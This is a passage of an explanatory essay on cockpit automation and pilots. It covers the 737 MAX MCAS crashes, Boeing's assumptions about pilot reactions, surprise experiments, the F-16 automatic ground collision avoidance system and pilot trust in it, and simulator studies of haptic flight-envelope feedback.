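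At 05:40:00, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS activated for nine seconds. The captain pulled back on the control column with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for only two seconds. MCAS activated again at 05:40:22. This time the captain trimmed for nine seconds, and the first officer twice suggested cutting off the trim. The crew probably did so at 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS commanded nose-down trim again, but the stabiliser did not move.

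The crew had found the right override within 40 seconds but had used it too early, leaving the stabiliser at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before the first activation. The engines were still close to take-off power and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots. As it sped up, the pilots needed more force to hold the column and to turn the trim wheel by hand.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. At about 05:43:11 someone apparently turned the trim motor back on, and the pilots made two brief nose-up trim inputs. They may have hoped to trim electrically because they could not do it by hand. Ten seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The pilots' average pull fell from 100 to 78 pounds in 3.5 seconds, and the nose dropped from half a degree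 above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. They pulled with up to 110 pounds again, but the nose kept dropping.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate without cause. It assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem in about one second and react within three more. On this basis it classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous", the category that covered the injuries on Qantas 72. Sumwalt attached an NTSB report to his testimony that lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

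- Pilots can readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately trim away any heavy control forces.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised.

| Flight | First responses | Cut off the trim motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Trimmed back | After several activations | Landed at Jakarta |
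| Lion Air 610 | Trimmed back; after the handover, mostly pulled | Never | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Pulled with about 90 lb, trimmed back part of the way | About 38 seconds after the first activation | Crashed |

In the run of 21 activations on Lion Air 610, the crew interrupted MCAS within four seconds in about half the cases and within seven in all of them, so slow reactions were not the main problem. The crew had some practice by then, but they still had not identified the cause. The assumption about reaction time suited a task that needed one quick correction, but with MCAS the pilots had to understand that something was moving the stabiliser repeatedly, trim it back fully and only then cut off the motor.

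The assumption that pilots would be strong enough to counter MCAS also looks doubtful. According to the NTSB report, Boeing held that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. This may be true after one activation, but two full activations without enough opposing trim in between move the stabiliser 5 degrees. The recorded pulls on the column show that even a much smaller mistrim was hard to hold at high speed.

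Boeing's pilots had tested the hazard in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this in flight. The stick shaker therefore did not activate, and no messages appeared about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The test pilots had only one fault to deal with and could see the trim wheel turning, while the airline crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most.

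The stick shaker also misled the MAX pilots, because the proper response to a stall warning is to lower the nose. Colgan 3407 showed that pilots should not fight a nose-down command while the shaker is active, but following that lesson on the MAX would have been disastrous. A pilot needs independent evidence to tell the two situations apart, such as the airspeed and attitude shown on the other side of the cockpit.

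The NTSB nevertheless holds the Ethiopian crew partly responsible. Aviation Week quotes the agency as saying that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures of the time. The trade publication AIN (2022) reports the agency's criticism that the pilots did not properly carry out the procedures for unreliable airspeed, a stall warning and a runaway stabiliser, and did not reduce power when the overspeed warning sounded. The criticism about power is persuasive, since the speed made everything else harder. But this defence of the aircraft depends on a crew carrying out several procedures correctly at once, and Boeing had never tested whether pilots could.

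### Experiments on surprise

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) used a simulator to compare how the same pilots handled a stall with and without surprise, which accidents cannot show. The 20 airline pilots had almost 7,000 flying hours on average. They first learned the FAA's stall recovery steps and practised on eight upsets, including four stalls. Each pilot then faced an identical stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half of them had the surprise stall first.

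The researchers produced the stall by adding a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and by moving the trim nose-up without telling the pilot. In the expected version, they told the pilot that a stall would come at a landmark. In the surprise version, the pilot believed that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about motion illusions. As the stall began, the researchers asked the pilot to rate motion sickness on a scale placed low in the cockpit, so that the pilot looked away from the displays.

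| Recovery step carried out correctly | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began with nose-down control | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough to end the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised, and 14 met fewer. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. But every pilot recovered, and on average they lost only 186 feet more height when surprised.

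The drop from 16 pilots to 6 shows that surprise disrupts the order in which pilots do things, not that they tend to pull back as the Colgan captain did. Pilots failed the criterion if they made a strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of pushing, so those who failed had not necessarily pulled back. One pilot pushed the column fully forward but failed because he was also rolling the wings level.

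The distraction also accounts for part of the delay, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge. The 4.1 seconds is close to the four that Boeing allowed, but the two figures measure different things. The experiment measured the time from the start of the tailwind, before the stall had developed, to the pilot's first control input, and on the MAX the first input was not enough. The pilots in the experiment had also practised the same recovery minutes earlier, so an airline pilot on an ordinary flight would probably take longer.

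Landman and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2013 experiment by Stephen Casner and two co-authors, in which airline pilots responded more slowly to unexpected abnormal events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. They criticise it for not checking how surprised the pilots were. In their own experiment, the average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10. Startle also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

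Chen and colleagues linked startle, not surprise, to slower responses, but the pilots they tested were only sorting digits. Both results could be right if startle slows simple responses and surprise mainly disrupts understanding.

The more serious risk, described in a study published by EASA, is that pilots discard a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. When the nose pitches down near the ground, that is probably to pull back on the controls. Landman and colleagues recommend varying the type and timing of emergencies in training, so that pilots practise working out what is happening as well as the manoeuvre. Their experiment did not test this recommendation.

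### The redesign and the rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made three main changes to MCAS. The software now compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ too much. This would have prevented every activation on the three flights, where the readings differed by between 20 and 59 degrees. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The comparison would not catch two sensors stuck at similar values, as on Lufthansa 1829.

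MCAS also now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so its movements can no longer add up. It also cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column. This limit matters most if the other safeguards fail, because a startled pilot who pulls back now has enough control to keep flying while looking for the cause, as the Lufthansa 1829 crew had needed to do.

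These changes deal with MCAS itself, whereas the NTSB's seven recommendations of September 2019 dealt with the process that had approved it, which the FAA was still using for other aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require the same of other manufacturers wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

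In its other, more ambitious recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and then write them into its rules. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no satisfactory method existed. The NTSB also wanted standards for systems that diagnose a failure and show the crew what to do first, and a requirement to install such systems. On the MAX, such a system might have identified the faulty sensor as the common cause of the stick shaker, the disagreeing airspeeds and the moving trim.

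The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs, and those assessments have to consider realistic pilot response times. The act leaves the FAA a lot of room to decide what counts as realistic. A test in which the pilot faces only one symptom, as in Boeing's simulator, would again produce times that are too short. A better test would include all the alarms the failure sets off and measure the time until the pilot has made the aircraft safe, rather than until the first movement of the controls.

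## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 and the pilots who fly with it

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes over the whole aircraft. MCAS on the 737 MAX moved only the stabiliser, and two crews fought it until they crashed. Fighter pilots value being in control, but the test pilots who worked on Auto GCAS came to trust it, mainly because it does not take over too early.

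The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. A fighter pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The share of deaths is probably higher than the share of losses because a pilot who is unaware of the danger has no reason to eject.

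### Thirty years of development

Engineers began work on the system in 1984, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* by Niedober, Ho and colleagues. The first version flew on a research F-16 and relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground below and gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 the team added a stored digital map of the terrain. Air Force funding had run out by 1996, so the team found a partner in Sweden. A version that worked across the full flight envelope flew in 1998.

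The system was hard to fund, partly because of attitudes to accidents. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that test pilots told them combat systems often get funding ahead of safety systems. Some decision makers also still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. Its supporters therefore promoted it as an improvement in combat as well as in safety.

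In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A business case prepared in 2005 and 2006 argued that fighters could meet this target only with Auto GCAS. The document was advocacy, but it rested on the fact that fighters had already received numerous ground warning systems, the alternative to Auto GCAS, and their rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed.

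Niedober and colleagues explain why warnings alone were not enough. Pilots switched off systems that warned too often. A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may misread it or pull the wrong way. The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in its F-16s in September 2014.

### From prediction to pull-up

The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. The inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's movement, places it on the stored terrain map.
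2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, by rolling to wings level and pulling 5 g.
3. It extracts a terrain profile from the map, covering the ground that the aircraft could reach from its position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile and adds buffers for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the model of the recovery.
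5. If the path clears the terrain, the computer does nothing. If the path and its buffers touch the terrain, the computer flies the recovery.
6. It hands control back as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Like any switching filter, the system checks whether the backup manoeuvre would still work, not whether the aircraft is on course to hit the ground. A pilot diving at a ground target is on such a course for much of the attack, so a system that reacted to that would make the attack impossible.

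The F-16 has only this one recovery manoeuvre. A fixed manoeuvre may not be the best escape from every valley, but engineers can verify it in advance, and the computer has only one path to predict. Hobbs and colleagues note that experimental versions for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less capable types choose among three or more manoeuvres. A cargo aircraft might need the choice because it cannot always climb steeply enough to clear a ridge and may have to turn away. One popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then fly it.

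### The 1.5-second criterion

To decide how long the system should wait, the engineers measured when pilots would pull up. Pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started a hard recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The engineers used the anxiety rating to help judge whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

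The engineers described each run by its "time available", which is how long a recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. They found that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Hobbs and colleagues date this work to 1995, and Niedober and colleagues date it to 1997. The earlier date looks more likely, because Niedober and colleagues cite a 1996 report on the criterion.

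Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the measure, and a rough calculation shows why time works better. If an aircraft dives at a constant speed and then pulls up at a constant load factor, it loses this much height:

height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the load factor and γ the dive angle. The table applies the formula to a 5 g pull at 400 knots over flat ground, with results rounded to the nearest 50 feet. It does not include the roll or the time the aircraft needs to reach 5 g.

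| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Covered in 1.5 seconds of diving | Height at which the recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 450 ft | 500 ft | 950 ft |
| 60° | 1,650 ft | 900 ft | 2,550 ft |

A fixed trigger height of 2,550 feet would therefore be right for the steeper dive but far too early for the shallower one. A trigger at 950 feet would be too late to save the aircraft in the steeper dive.

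Niedober and colleagues summarise the pilots' preferences as a recovery that is aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely. How hard an aircraft can pull depends on its type, but they hold that the 1.5 seconds applies to all aircraft. This is a bold generalisation, because airline pilots seldom dive towards terrain and their limit of comfort may be very different.

The 1.5 seconds is also an error budget. The system has to start the recovery a little before the last possible instant because the map, the navigation system and the prediction are imperfect, and the buffers for these errors must together fit within the 1.5 seconds. Koltai and colleagues describe the recovery as starting with exactly 1.5 seconds available, which would be the case if the buffers used the whole budget.

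The engineers also used the criterion to argue against relying on warnings. Earlier research had shown that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to reliably start a proper recovery. A useful warning must therefore come more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so by this criterion it is always a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible and that the computer has to fly the recovery.

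The test flights measured when pilots wanted to pull up. Pilots may well accept a spoken warning or a warning symbol a few seconds before that, and the F-16 has both, but the argument assumes that they dislike an early warning as much as an early loss of control. A better reason for automating the recovery is that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

### Why avoiding the collision ranks last

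The designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Although this order puts the system's purpose last, Hobbs and colleagues consider it critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

The "do no harm" principle mostly limits when the system can act. It must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack, when the aircraft is too slow, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. If the navigation system failed, for example, the computer might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its components are still sending signals and that the signal values are reasonable.

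On Qantas 72, the computers acted on an angle of attack that was absurd for an airliner in cruise. Auto GCAS can be stricter about the data it acts on because the pilot is nearly always flying safely without it. If it shuts down after a fault, the pilot loses automatic protection against hitting the ground but can still fly the aircraft normally.

The system intervenes late because of the "do not impede" requirement. Intervening earlier would leave more room for errors in the map or the prediction and would probably prevent a few more crashes, but it would also take control from pilots who were about to pull up anyway. The designers accepted the smaller margin because not impeding the mission ranks above avoiding collisions.

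This order can save more lives than the reverse, because pilots can switch the system off. In an invented example, a cautious version prevents 98% of ground collisions while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that it is off in a tenth of dangerous situations. It would prevent about 88% of collisions overall, fewer than a version that prevents only 90% but always stays on. The designers had reason to worry about pilots switching the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's opinion that a single false fly-up, meaning a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so.

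The right balance depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. Lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. But an unnecessary 5 g pull-up can ruin an attack or bring a low-flying fighter into an enemy's view.

### What the pilot controls

The pilot can choose between two levels of protection. The normal mode has buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" mode shrinks them so that the pilot can fly very low without triggering recoveries, but it gives less protection. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made test pilots more willing to trust the system.

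Before a recovery, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view ahead. They move towards each other as time runs out, and the recovery starts when they meet. The pilot can keep control by pulling up before then. The display also shows when the recovery starts and ends.

Pilots can also start a recovery themselves. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, published on a flight medicine website, describes a demonstration in an F-16. The pilot rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed a button, and the computer immediately took control. The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015) compares this pilot-activated recovery with Auto GCAS, which makes similar control inputs without waiting for the pilot. The button helps pilots who know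 they are disoriented, but many accidents happen because the pilot doesn't know, and in those cases only the automatic system helps.

These controls give F-16 pilots a quick way to override the automation, which the Lufthansa 1829 crew lacked, although pilots close to the ground may have little time to decide that a recovery is mistaken.

### The record since 2014

The system's first credited save came within months of its introduction. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that in February 2015 it received credit for keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports four saves by September 2016.

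The best-known save happened over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots lost consciousness, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice called out the altitude near 11,000 feet and, at around 8,000, gave a warning to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student to recover three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder.

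This save is unusually strong evidence because the student was unconscious and could not respond to the electronic voice or the experienced instructor telling him what to do. At an average descent of more than 900 feet per second, he would have hit the ground a few seconds later. Other saves may be harder to judge if the pilot was conscious and might have pulled up at the last moment.

The official count of aircraft and pilots saved by the system kept rising. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots as of November 2023.

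JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports an announcement in which Lockheed Martin's head in Israel gave the same numbers, preceded by "at least". The company may have been repeating an old figure, so the current total could be higher.

These totals count only successes, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, but Koltai and colleagues describe this figure as the share of past accidents that the designers meant it to prevent. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the system has worked in service.

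The requirements indicate where the remaining accidents are likely to come from. The system will not act if the pilot has switched it off, if the aircraft is landing or too slow, or if a supporting subsystem has failed. It also cannot protect an aircraft that stalls or loses its engine near the ground, because its only manoeuvre needs lift from the wing and enough speed to climb. In the reduced-buffer mode, a small error in the map or the predicted path matters more.

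Other pilots crash because their aircraft don't have the system. Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their aircraft flew into the ground. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had rescued later visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander told the audience, in an auditorium named after George, that the system could have saved both men.

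The system has spread slowly through the F-16 fleet. The Aviationist reported that every US Air Force F-16 received the upgrade in 2014, but Lockheed Martin says it was installed on just over 600 newer F-16s, with older ones due to follow in 2020. The older aircraft had to wait for a different version because the original required digital flight control computers.

The F-35 received the system in 2019. More than 3,200 F-35s should eventually carry it, and the programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s. In May 2026 the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system, according to captions in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

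The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System extends the idea to collisions between aircraft. It evaluates nine possible manoeuvres, because another aircraft can move and may approach from any side. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined version that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. Hobbs and Li point out that none of these systems uses machine learning, though they treat Auto GCAS as a model for supervising controllers that do.

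### Why the test pilots trusted it

Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown it. The 14 men and one woman were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with the system. The pilots answered an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and social events after work.

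*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which draws on the same interviews, reports that avoiding false alarms was the main driver of pilots' trust. Pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have. Once they no longer feared interference, they became much more willing to accept the system.

The pilots interviewed also liked the manoeuvre. The automatic recovery rolls the aircraft upright and pulls hard, as pilots learn to do to avoid the ground, which helps them quickly recognise what the aircraft is doing and why. The 737 MAX crews lacked this help because nothing in their training resembled a stabiliser that repeatedly moved nose-down. Familiarity may also keep pilots from fighting the recovery, but the interviews measured only whether they liked it.

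The pilots trusted the system more because they knew how often it had worked in tests and because its makers had a good reputation. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some thought more highly of the system before flying it because they respected the team behind it. They were also more willing to believe in a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did.

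Eleven of the pilots marked their trust in the system on a graph of trust against capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two matched. They placed their initial trust well below the line, meaning they trusted the system too little, and their later trust only slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the healthy scepticism that test pilots learn as part of their job.

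The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks, because the pilots rated the system's capability themselves. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still be on the line. The pilots presumably also reported their starting points from memory, and people who have come to like something may exaggerate how sceptical they used to be.

The pilots also rated how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer does it and decides whether to tell the human. About 65% chose level 7, where the computer does the job and always reports what it did.

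Niedober and colleagues put the same question to 15 of the system's engineers, and 80% also chose level 7. When asked to guess the pilots' answer, 46% of the engineers correctly chose level 7, more than chose any other level. The pilots' choice is striking for a group that values independence, but they could interrupt the system and switch it off, so their answer doesn't mean that they would accept level 7 without those controls.

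The 15 pilots had helped to develop the system, so they were probably inclined to favour it, and Koltai and colleagues warn of a bias towards positive answers. Some of the pilots also speculated that younger pilots, or those from more hierarchical air forces, would accept the system more readily. All 15 were American, so the study could not test the idea about other air forces.

### Rumours, rescues and reputation

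A pilot may form an opinion of Auto GCAS long before experiencing a recovery. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that it had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it installed. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with a different system. Koltai and colleagues attribute the confusion to similar names, heavy use of acronyms and the system's long history, and possibly to rumours from its opponents.

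Stories of saves can counteract such rumours. The Air Force released the cockpit video of the Arizona rescue in September 2016, so pilots everywhere could watch the system work. The rescue is easy to understand and could have happened to any of them. But a few dramatic successes are a poor guide to how often the system works, and they could make pilots trust it too much.

An activation may also hurt the pilot's reputation. If the system only acts after an alert pilot would have pulled up, every correct activation suggests that the pilot was not alert. The system records each one. This could be embarrassing in a profession where some people still think ground collisions weed out weak pilots, so a pilot might prefer to call a correct activation false.

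Several of the test pilots said the system would be good for their colleagues but they didn't need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues worry that this attitude could lead pilots to leave the system off. A hard turn can make even a highly skilled pilot lose consciousness, so the confidence that fighter pilots need in combat may keep some of them from using a system that could save them.

### What operational pilots reported

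A later online survey covered 142 operational F-16 pilots. They had not built or tested the system, so their answers are more informative about ordinary use. The survey linked their trust to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. Only about 12% of them had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system by its reputation, their training and the absence of problems.

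A pilot who has flown for months without a nuisance activation has learned that the system does not interfere, but has learned little about whether it would work in an emergency. One engineer in the earlier study made a similar distinction when predicting the pilots' trust, marking separate points for trust that the system would save the aircraft and trust that it would stay out of the way.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used data from 142 active-duty pilots to test a standard model of why people adopt technology. In this model, people find a technology more useful if it is easy to use, and they use it more if they find it useful. The study estimated both relationships at once with structural equation modelling. Ease of use had a significant but medium-sized relationship with usefulness, while usefulness had a strong relationship with use.

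The weaker link makes sense because Auto GCAS works in the background and needs no action from the pilot, so pilots are unlikely to find it difficult to use. For the same reason, "use" can mean little more than leaving it on, choosing a mode and not interrupting it.

The strong link between how useful pilots say the system is and how much they say they use it is less convincing as evidence that one causes the other. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, and a pilot who always leaves the system on may call it useful to be consistent. Records of how often pilots switched the system off or selected the reduced-buffer mode would be a better test.

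The 15 test pilots could give only their recollections, a limitation that a longer field study could address. Lachance describes the Air Force's plan to follow operational pilots for four years as they got used to the system. In the first phase, researchers were to visit six bases, including Aviano in Italy and Kunsan and Osan in South Korea, as well as Air National Guard units. They also sent out a large survey in April 2015. By asking about trust as it developed, they could record what pilots thought before and after a save or a false activation became widely known.

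All these studies concern fighter pilots, who get an unusually large benefit from the system relative to its drawbacks. F-16 pilots put up with any nuisance activations, but the system also saves their own lives. A drone operator whose safety filter protects only people on the ground gets the interruptions without the personal benefit, and might be quicker to switch it off. Fighter pilots also know their aircraft's limits well and train for hard pull-ups, so they can judge better than most people whether an intervention came at the right time.

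### The chevrons and lower flying

The test pilots disagreed most about the chevrons. Supporters pointed out that the symbols show an automatic recovery is coming, early enough for the pilot to pull up first. Opponents feared that pilots would use them to judge how close they could get to the ground. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on.

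Both sides have a point. The chevrons tell a pilot who has lost track of the ground that a recovery is seconds away, but a pilot who is deliberately flying low can use the shrinking gap between them to fly lower still. Lyons and colleagues found that the chevrons increased trust by helping pilots anticipate the system, but also warn that the design depends on pilots flying as they did before they had it.

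There are signs that some pilots will not. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change the way they fly, and one said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. These comments were about the whole system, so they don't show that the chevrons were responsible. They also don't show that the pilots flew dangerously, since flying lower can be a legitimate advantage in combat.

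If the system prevents 98% of ground collisions, riskier flying would cancel out the benefit only if pilots got into 50 times as many dangerous situations. Riskier flying is a greater concern where the system gives less protection, such as in the reduced-buffer mode, or when a pilot learns to fly lower with the system and then moves to an aircraft without it. The low pass at Habsheim ended in a crash even though the protection worked.

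Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment to settle the matter. Some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, and the researchers would compare how much each group's altitude changed from its earlier flights. They would also measure the pilots' trust, sense of risk and confidence in flying low.

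## Simulator experiments on letting pilots feel or see the limit

The chevrons warn an F-16 pilot that the software is about to act, but an A320's sidestick gives no such warning, because a pull feels the same whether the computers carry out all of it or only part. The speed scale shows where the angle-of-attack protection begins, but the pilot has to be looking at it, and the main display has no marking for the load factor limit. At Bilbao, the pilots could not feel through their sticks that the software was blocking their flare.

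Designers of the first fly-by-wire airliners left out haptic feedback partly because motorised sticks were bulky, needed a lot of power and were hard to certify. Smaller ones now exist. *Haptic Feedback for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, argues that the lack of this feedback may have contributed to two accidents. One is AirAsia 8501, an A320 whose autopilot disconnected after a rudder system fault. The pilot took nine seconds to respond, and by then the aircraft had banked 54 degrees. It later stalled and crashed. A push on the hand might well have alerted a pilot who wasn't looking at the display.

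The case is weaker for the other accident, Air France 447. That crew had not responded to the stall warning, and any cue that relied on airspeed would have failed along with the speed displays.

### Making a limit felt

Van Baelen, Ellerbroek, van Paassen and Mulder, all at Delft, describe the feel of a stick by the force needed to hold it at each angle. Their simulator's stick normally needs about 1 newton per degree, up to 18 degrees. In their design, a motor changes both this force and the neutral point, where the stick rests, when the aircraft is in a buffer zone just inside the flight envelope.

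| Cue | When it starts | What the pilot feels |
|---|---|---|
| Force pulse, or "tick" | On entering the buffer zone | 10 N for a tenth of a second, towards the right correction |
| Added stiffness | In the buffer zone, growing towards the limit | A heavier stick, but only in the direction that makes things worse |
| Stick shaker | Halfway through the low-speed buffer | A 5 N vibration, 20 times a second |
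| Neutral point moves forward | When the aircraft is too slow to hold 1 g safely | The stick moves forward by itself |
| Neutral point moves back | From 20 knots below the maximum speed, if the aircraft is accelerating | The stick moves back by itself |

The stiffness follows a simple rule:

stiffness = normal stiffness × [1 + K × (x − x start)/(x limit − x start)]

Here x is the angle of attack, load factor or speed, and the buffer runs from x start to x limit. K is 3 for angle of attack and 2 for the others. If the buffer runs from 10 to 12 degrees, pulling at an angle of attack of 11 degrees takes 2.5 times the usual force. At 12 degrees it takes four times the usual force, so full back stick needs about 72 newtons instead of 18. The stiffness does not increase beyond the limit.

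Helicopter designers have marked engine limits with a different cue, a step in force at a particular control position. Van Baelen preferred a pulse for the airliner because its timing depends on the aircraft's state rather than the stick's position.

The pulse and the shaker inform the pilot, who still has to choose a correction and make it. A moving neutral point guides the pilot, because anyone who relaxes and follows the stick makes the recommended input. Added stiffness is in between, because it discourages the wrong input without producing the right one. A pilot who leaves the stick at its neutral point doesn't feel the added stiffness.

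### An icing test with seven airline pilots

In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) tested an earlier combination of stick stiffness and vibration in Delft's moving simulator. Seven airline pilots, averaging about 9,700 flying hours, flew an approach to Amsterdam in freezing rain and one to Nice through a microburst, a violent downdraught that spreads out near the ground. They flew each approach with conventional protections and with a new system. The new system combined the stick feedback with limits that adapted to the state of the aircraft, and it showed limits on speed, bank and vertical speed on the main display.

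Ice shrinks the flight envelope without changing the limits in a conventional system. In a level turn, leaving out thrust, the steepest bank the wing can support follows from:

cos φ max = (V stall / V)²

An aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stall speed can bank to about 54 degrees before it stalls. If ice raises the stall speed by 10%, that limit falls to 44 degrees.

With the new system, the pilots kept significantly larger margins in angle of attack, speed and bank during the icing approach. They also moved the stick more slowly and rated their workload lower. One pilot flew faster after seeing the limits narrow, then banked more steeply in the turn because the display showed there was room. In the microburst, the margins did not differ significantly. The pilots followed the escape procedure they had practised for years, whatever the display showed. They still reported a lower workload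 with the new system.

Most pilots did not feel they were fighting the controls. On a scale where 10 meant no fighting, the average rating was 7.3 for icing and 8.7 for windshear. The pilots ranked the speed limit on the display as the most useful addition and the speed limit on the stick second.

The icing experiment tested the three changes only together, so it gives little evidence about the effect of the stick itself. Limits that adapt to ice could have widened the margins without any feedback. The system also depended on good real-time estimates of the wind and of the wing's lost lift, which an airliner may not have.

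### Four experiments with the redesigned stick

Van Baelen first tested all five cues on 11 professional Airbus pilots, again with icing and windshear. Neither their performance nor their safety margins changed significantly. The pilots said the feedback did not get in their way and made them more aware of the situation. However, they could not always tell why a cue had come or which way the tick was pointing. The results varied widely because the scenarios gave the pilots a lot of freedom.

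The second experiment added a display that explained the cues. It marked where each one would start and used thicker lines for stronger forces. Sixteen professional Airbus pilots flew a windshear encounter, a go-around and a sidestep, in which the pilot lines up with one runway and then moves across to a parallel one. The display made no significant difference to performance or margins. The pilots understood the feedback better with it and liked the feedback slightly more, and Van Baelen recommends providing such a display on the basis of those comments.

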